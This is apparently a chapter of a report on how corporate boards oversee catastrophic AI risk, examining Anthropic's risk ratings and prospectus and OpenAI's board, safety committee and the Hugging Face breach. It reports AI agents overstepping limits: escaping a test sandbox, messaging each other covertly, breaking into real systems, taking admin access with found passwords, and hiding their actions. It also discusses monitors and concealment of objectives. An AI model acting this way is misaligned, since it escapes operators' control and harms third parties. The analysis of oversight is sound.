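Including the rejected complaints is sensible because it means the board does not have to rely entirely on the investigators' judgment of what deserves its attention. Boeing's employees had no such route to their board. But Anthropic's procedure covers only breaches of the policy. The experts could follow every step and still be wrong, so an employee who thinks a "low" risk is really high may not be alleging a breach, and her best option is to comment on the draft.

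### The February report as a document

The February Risk Report is about 100 pages long. Its executive summary contains a three-page table with the ratings in the bottom row.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organization that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research and greatly speed it up | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups use a model to get known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
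| Better-resourced groups use a model to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no probability for any of these ratings. Below the table, Anthropic concludes that the risks are "low" for each danger, although it rated three of the four "very low" in the table. It therefore uses "low" both as a specific rating and as a loose description of all the ratings. This matters mainly because the difference between "low" and "very low" became important six months later.

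The company does give a number for the kinds of sabotage it prioritizes, which are those that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The harm from such an increase depends on the initial likelihood. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. At 10%, an increase of half would add five percentage points. If the chance of such sabotage were 1 in 100, the expected increase would be 0.05 percentage points, equivalent to four million expected deaths among eight billion people. The 1 in 100 is hypothetical, and Anthropic might consider it far too high. But many people would call a 1% chance "low", and a board could not decide whether to accept it without knowing the size of the harm.

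Redactions are less of a problem for directors than for the public. Anthropic can remove trade secrets, private information and details that would help an attacker from the published version, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. In the February report, one appendix is redacted except for its title. The July version of the policy also narrowed access within the company. It requires that at least 200 employees receive the full text, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance did. The change may protect secrets better, but fewer people can now tell the board if the report has left something out.

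### From "very low" to "low"

Several times in less than a year, Anthropic has rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first rating is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Occasion | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
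| April 2026 | Update on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Launch of Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |

In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". It had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions of the model, active attempts to hide what the model was doing. A reader who saw only the rating would have missed the increase. When it launched Opus 5 in July, Anthropic reported no new concerning signs of misalignment and again rated the risk "very low".

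Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30 the company disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside contractor's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of its own tests, where the model had internet access by design.

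Anthropic later said it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain. According to Mowshowitz, the individual claims in the August report still pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose the higher rating out of caution. He thinks the higher rating is right, even for someone who accepts all the claims.

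Greater uncertainty is a reason for greater concern. Suppose a safety team is sure the risk is 0.1%. After an incident, it still thinks 0.1% is most likely, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it has misunderstood its models and the risk is 5%. The overall probability is now 0.9 × 0.1% plus 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%, nearly six times as high, though the team's best estimate hasn't changed. A single word can't show the board whether the danger has grown or the company has become less sure of it. Greater danger might call for new safeguards and greater uncertainty for more testing, so a board would do better with a best estimate and a range.

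The same report corrected an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic discovered that it had left its bioweapon filters off on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it had not considered those platforms in February, and it has now raised its published rating of the risk its models posed then from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

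Better wording in the February report could not have protected directors from that error, because the experts didn't know about the gap when they wrote it. A director might have found the gap by asking for a list of everywhere the company's models run and which safeguards apply in each place. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, because few readers would have discovered the error themselves.

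### How the words combine

According to Mowshowitz, the August report is 186 pages long and almost all of it is meaningfully new. A director who reads an average board pack in four hours spends 65 seconds on each page. At that pace, this report alone would take nearly three and a half hours.

Its argument about misalignment first divides the problem into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each part is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

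The arithmetic is correct, but the company gives the probabilities in words rather than numbers. It considers severe misalignment of the second kind "very unlikely" and thinks it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment occurs. One director might read this as a 1% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance of failing to prevent the harm, which gives 0.3%. Another might read it as 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%. Although the two directors interpret each phrase fairly similarly, their results differ by a factor of more than eight. The experiments on verbal probabilities suggest that disagreements of this size would be common.

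The terms also depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they could not do much harm without showing it in their written reasoning or actions. The company's report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Misalignment would then be both more likely and harder to catch, and the true risk could be far above any figure that treats those two probabilities as independent.

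Mowshowitz agrees that the first claim is probably true for now. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice trouble, since it found the July break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. He also thinks the company concedes several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. Even so, he was somewhat reassured, mainly because Anthropic disclosed so many mistakes it could have kept quiet about.

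### What the ratings commit Anthropic to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't define "low" or "very low", and a change from one rating to the other doesn't automatically trigger any action. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it raised the rating in August. It did not plan to release Model 2, its strongest internal model, but that may be because the model is specialized for internal work, or for other reasons.

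In a Risk Report, Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards in line with the report's description of them, or to recording and reporting any differences. It must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. A board can check the first commitment quite easily, but the second is a matter of judgment, and a vague rating makes that judgment hard to dispute.

The company could fix part of this by printing a range beside each word, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over the next year for "low". If the experts can't estimate the risk to within a factor of ten, the board needs to know that, and the company could give a wider range. The company and the board could also agree beforehand on what a higher rating would trigger, such as an outside review or a vote by the directors.

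### Other developers' rules

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the 2025 versions of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | The board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the report afterwards; must approve it if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or someone he appoints | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports; the board can reverse decisions |
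| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | No specific step for the board of Alphabet, its parent company |
| Meta | A leadership team | No specific step for the board |

OpenAI's directors have broader powers on paper than Anthropic's, because they can demand a report on any subject and reverse any decision. But they have to know there is something to ask about. Anthropic's board receives its documents without asking, so it depends less on executives to volunteer bad news. The strongest arrangement would combine automatic reports with a committee that can call for more. OpenAI's rules don't show how the SSC has used its powers.

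Neither Alphabet's nor Meta's framework includes a step for the board, so an executive at either company could follow it exactly without telling a director about a dangerous test result. Directors may still hear about AI safety through the audit committees and ordinary risk reporting that both companies have.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on the risk a company would accept. Without a limit, a director who receives a clear estimate of a risk can't tell whether the company considers it too high.

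### What the law sends to directors

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let employees who work on the gravest risks make anonymous reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

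This is broader than Anthropic's own complaints procedure because it covers dangers as well as broken rules. Executives also can't lawfully keep a report from the board just because they disagree with it. But an employee has to be worried enough to file a report in the first place. At Credit Suisse, many people knew about the broken risk limits, but few pressed the matter.

The statute requires less for routine assessments. A developer must describe its internal governance in a published framework, but it does not have to send its directors each assessment of catastrophic risk. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally. A company could therefore comply while sending the agency a summary that its own board had not seen.

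The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more directly with boards. It is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to have someone assure that body that the company's methods of assessing and reducing those risks are adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The code doesn't specify how reports to that body should be written, so a company might comply even if its risk committee received only "amber, unchanged" every quarter.

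### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, a document that tells investors about a company and its risks, has about 240,000 words, of which 69,800 describe risk factors. Reading the risk factors at 240 words a minute would take 4 hours and 51 minutes. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 of 335 pages devoted to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

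The dangers of AI explain only part of the length of Anthropic's risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Meta's risk factors ran to 15,600 words when it went public, and that those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody expects to endanger humanity, ran to 50,400. Many of Anthropic's warnings concern ordinary business risks, such as paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing that its customers might not need.

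Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Earlier studies of company filings had found no such warnings, even at large AI developers. Anthropic also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. It warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

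Some of the warnings describe incidents that have already happened. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

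Commentators disagree about how candid these risk factors are. Mills calls them the wildest in history and the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as a routine problem and tries to sound like a normal business. Both are probably right, since the warnings are extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with a chief executive's view that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

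Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers harms to other people only insofar as they could cost Anthropic money. In a sentence that Ortutay quotes, for example, Anthropic warns that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, also notes that the company mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and the loss of their skills not at all. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate statement of the risks to the public.

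Part of this objection is to prospectus law, which exists to protect investors. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Its directors so have more reason than most directors to ask about harm to people who aren't investors, although only stockholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The Risk Reports already cover some of what Chakravorti wants, but only for catastrophic risks.

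### How liability shapes the warnings

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus contained a false statement about something important or was misleading because it left out a fact. The company has very few defenses. Investors can also sue each director, who must then show that she investigated with reasonable care and believed the document was accurate. The statutory protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings does not cover initial public offerings, though judges have developed a similar protection.

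These rules made it risky for Anthropic to leave human extinction out of its prospectus, because Amodei has talked about it publicly for years. If Anthropic had left it out and an AI disaster had then wiped out the share price, investors' lawyers could easily have quoted him to show that the company knew of the risk. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of candor, because Anthropic's lawyers would probably have insisted on it whatever the company's values.

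Liability also explains the detailed account of the break-ins. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet to continue because the company had warned investors that security problems might occur when, according to the plaintiffs, it already knew that one had occurred. A company that has had an incident is at less legal risk if it describes the incident than if it warns only that one could happen.

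The same pressure can discourage frankness elsewhere. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A plaintiff could quote the August Risk Report to show that the company knew its models had become riskier. Board papers can end up in court too, as Boeing's did, so an executive who follows legal advice may prefer a bland phrase to a frank estimate. SB 53 counters this pressure by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could easily defend a word as vague as "low".

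Anthropic's directors can be personally liable for the prospectus, so they have a strong reason to read all 69,800 words of its risk factors. They could also use the risk factors to question the Risk Reports. According to Nolan, the company warns investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure misalignment may decline as a result. The "low" rating in August depended heavily on the claim that the models are not good at hiding things. Both statements can be true, because the models could have improved at concealment and still not be good at it. A director could ask the safety team how much more they would have to improve before the rating changed, and how the company would find out.

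## What OpenAI's boards were told about safety, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's directors have the formal power to demand any report and reverse any decision, but how useful that power is depends on what they find out. More is publicly known about what directors learn at OpenAI than at any other AI developer. Most of this information emerged from a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, an agreement with two state attorneys general and a serious security breach. Some of it is sworn testimony, often from people with a stake in the dispute. Much of the rest is OpenAI's own account or its critics' allegations, and only a little comes from outside investigators.

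### What former directors said they were not told

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board oversaw the for-profit subsidiary that built and sold its models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, were on the board in 2022 and 2023. Both gave video depositions that the jury in Musk's case saw in May 2026.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who followed the trial, noted that Toner was not surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Toner concluded that chief executive Sam Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

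A third former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she had reasons to help his case, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

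Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner and McCauley lost their fight with Altman, replied to them in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair defense of treating the launch as minor, since few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But when executives decide which launches to mention to the board, it can oversee only those launches.

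The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released a year later, is more serious because it concerns a safety check. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Molo's account was true without any knowledge of the facts himself.

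If Molo is right, the false statement damaged oversight more than the missing review did, because a director who is told that a model needs no review has no reason to ask for one.

According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley also said Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board. That director could check the claim by asking McCauley, but directors had no equally simple way to check a claim about a safety review unless they knew someone on the safety staff who would talk to them. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

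Even honest reports might have left the directors unsure how dangerous the models were. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. She said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The dismissal, the review and the verdict

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

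The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the decision last, partly because they explained it poorly. Employees and investors had to choose a side on the basis of one vague phrase. A few examples might have persuaded some of them that the board had a case.

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

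Trust and safety are hard to separate this neatly. The old directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about safety, so if they couldn't believe him, they couldn't tell how safe the products were. They might have had no particular worry about any model and still have thought they couldn't oversee the next one. Outsiders can't check how the law firm dealt with this, because OpenAI published only the summary.

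Altman responded under oath in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He agreed that trust had broken down and described "a big difference of opinion".

The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. He had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. Because the claims were late, the court did not decide whether they had done so. It also made no finding on whether Altman misled the directors, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the testimony against him.

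### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after the crisis. Its first members included Altman, three other directors and five of the company's technical and policy leaders. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board the month before, became its chair, and the committee gained the power to delay releases.

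Its position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, lists them. The most important for the committee are these:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
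- It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe meetings of the company's board.
- The company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The right to observe meetings lets the chair hear discussions directly and compare them with the reports he receives. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the company needed the committee's approval to resume a risky internal test.

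Kolter testified at Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He testified that the committee had met no pushback and that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

Kolter's testimony is sworn evidence that an AI company's oversight body has done more than approve what executives proposed, though he was a defense witness describing his own committee's work. By comparison, the Israeli boards whose minutes researchers studied went against their chief executives completely in only 0.9% of votes. The number of releases the SSC reviewed and the reasons for the delays are not public. If it had reviewed 20 releases, two formal delays would be a rate of 10%, but if five of the 20 had deserved a delay, the committee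 would have missed three.

The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones because they suggest that the committee noticed gaps in what the company gave it, which is hard for part-time directors to do. According to Kolter, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, all for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

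Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight role. But the SSC needs staff to use its powers well, because a committee with access to every document can still miss an important one if it employs nobody to read them.

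### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. They were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave each other messages. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated this way and about 700 had joined the attack.

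The table shows the main warnings. The first row comes from employees who spoke anonymously to *The New York Times*, which also saw their messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account. The other rows come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Warning | Who judged it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
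| Months before the breach | Two employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Top executives | Testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible |
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes no decision |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff | The test did not need to stop |
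| July 5 | Agents had crashed a shared internal service and taken control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Repair the service; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | Stop the tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, before the last of these warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the platform as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its models were involved until July 20.

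The decision on June 27 is the hardest to judge. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so the on-call staff may have thought signs of hacking were normal. They may also have seen so many harmless alerts that they expected another, like the hospital staff with alarm fatigue. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff misunderstood the danger or understood and accepted it.

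The failure in early July is clearer. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders had connected the message board to a hacking test. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a security fault in one service and had it repaired. If the three groups had combined what they knew, they could have seen that the agents had repeatedly got past their restrictions and were sharing what they learned. On July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again.

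In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the breach, and that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were, but this is less true of the July 5 warning. By then, responders had found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the tests resumed two days later.

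The two employees' emails failed in a different way, because their warning was specific and reached people who could act on it. According to the *Times*, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so OpenAI could release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

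The employees were therefore right about a weakness that mattered. It is harder to say how unreasonable the executives were, because the number of similar false warnings is not public. But monitoring the tests would have been a modest precaution compared with canceling them, and worth taking even if most such warnings were false.

### Whether the committee knew

The coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in September 2026 and could not tell whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes before the breach. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation into the breach. The coalition asked the company to disclose how it had kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light, and what the committee had done in response.

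The committee could easily have missed the problem even if nobody meant to hide it. The delays Kolter described all concerned model releases. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. The SSC's remit also includes development, so the committee could have asked about internal tests, but it would have needed a reason to.

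Timing was another obstacle. Less than seven weeks passed between the internal team's observations in late May and the attack, so a committee that received quarterly reports might have heard nothing in between. To be useful here, a report would have had to go to the directors as soon as something serious happened.

An immediate report might not have been enough either. If the incident leaders had written to the SSC on July 6, they would probably have described a security fault that staff had found and were fixing, because they did not know about the message board. Every statement could have been true, and a director would have had good reason to feel reassured. Unlike the executive in the cheap talk model, no one responsible for OpenAI's response in early July seems to have understood the danger well enough to report it accurately.

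### What OpenAI has changed

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and for the US government, and he has published his own estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Like Kolter, he does not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the company, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, because the 2025 agreement required that by late October the nonprofit have a second director who is not on the company's board.

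Christiano's expertise may matter more than his single vote, because a director who has run safety research is more likely to notice when a board paper leaves out a test. Christiano could also have seen why it mattered that separate agents were exchanging messages, if anyone had told him about it.

OpenAI now also expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule will cause some needless interruptions, but it relies less on a tired engineer's judgment.

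The company is also writing rules on which incidents staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. Its published outline does not require anyone to inform the SSC. The directors could ask for such a requirement, for example automatic notice within a day whenever an agent gets past a control meant to contain it.

The SSC may no longer have one team that can give it a full picture of catastrophic risk. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed such risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to a correction in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Specialists who work close to the models may spot problems sooner.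 But the July incident showed how easily separate groups can each hold part of a warning, and the SSC now depends heavily on one executive to put the parts together.

### Outside assessors and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI has also turned to embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. On June 26, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the breach. For its tests, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator with only those materials could not have seen the alert that sounded in OpenAI's internal systems on June 27, but an assessor inside the company might have.

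An assessor would need more than access to be useful to the board. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report before publication. A company has good reasons to check such a report for secrets and security details, but if executives can also edit what an assessor tells the directors, the board is again reading management's version. The SSC would benefit most from an assessor who could brief it privately, without anyone's approval.

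A dispute over three dismissals has made contact with outside evaluators such as METR more sensitive. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. They deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he regards talking to METR as part of the job.

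OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". This could be true, since a researcher can be right about a danger and still mishandle confidential material. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who sees an odd test result may wait for stronger evidence before telling anyone. The SSC could find out more by interviewing the three and some of their former colleagues without executives present.

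### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

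The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it is not a Caremark claim against the directors. But the state also sued the nonprofit, the SSC's parent organization, which must now answer for the breach. The same attorney general's office had relied on the nonprofit to oversee safety when it allowed the restructuring a year earlier.

The case could also establish what the directors knew. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the suit goes ahead, the state can seek minutes, board papers and internal emails. Such documents are the main reason so much is known about Boeing's board.

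### Communication, authority, staffing and incentives

If the former directors are right, the ChatGPT launch was a simple failure of communication, and a rule that executives must tell the board about every public launch would have easily prevented it. A reporting rule would have been less help in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because a chief executive willing to mislead colleagues about a safety review could also mislead the board in a required report. The directors would have needed to hear directly from the safety staff.

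In November 2023 the directors had formal authority but too little support to use it. The SSC has narrower authority, covering only safety and security, but Kolter's testimony suggests that executives respect it when the committee asks for a delay. Nobody yet knows what would happen if the committee blocked a release that most employees and investors wanted.

Before the Hugging Face breach, communication failed mainly among staff well below the board. If the *Times* account is accurate, incentives explain the executives' response to the two employees better than communication does. A clearer email would not have changed the release date. The SSC can require precautions and its members are not responsible for delivering a launch, so it might have changed the decision, but only if the employees' warning had reached it.

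Staffing is the cheapest of these problems to reduce. If California's figure of more than 80 losses of control is right, one full-time committee employee could have kept a list of them, called the engineers involved and looked for patterns. That person could also have asked each month for the alerts that staff had decided not to escalate. The June 27 alert would have been on the list two weeks before the attack.

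## Whether a board can judge risks with no track record

A permanent loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can give a board a list of past cases, as an employee of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have done for the alerts of June and July 2026. A director who asks how likely such a loss is will hear somebody's personal estimate, and the published estimates are harder to compare than they look.

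### What the published numbers cover

On the day he joined the nonprofit's board, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three, that AI capabilities would accelerate rapidly and lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the numbers express his beliefs and show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

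The two figures imply that Christiano expects the yearly risk to grow. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so to reach 15% the second and third years would have to average about 6%. A board could use this in planning, because a safeguard that takes 18 months to build would arrive when, on his view, the yearly risk is already higher than today's.

Dario Amodei's number is better known but vaguer. When asked about his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, he said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given his range as 10% to 25% and described the event as AI destroying humanity. A summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), gives the same range for the collapse of civilization,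 which billions of people might survive. A director who had seen all three reports couldn't tell whether Amodei had changed his mind or journalists had paraphrased him differently.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years |
| Amodei, June 2025 | 10% to 25% | AI destroys humanity (Axios' description) | None reported |
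| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 10% to 25% | Collapse of civilization | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |

Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. At a constant yearly rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, a quarter of Christiano's figure for the coming year. The two estimates could still be consistent, since people could lose control of AI without dying out. Christiano's earlier estimates varied widely with the event in question. In 2023 he gave an 11% chance that an AI takeover kills most people, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI.

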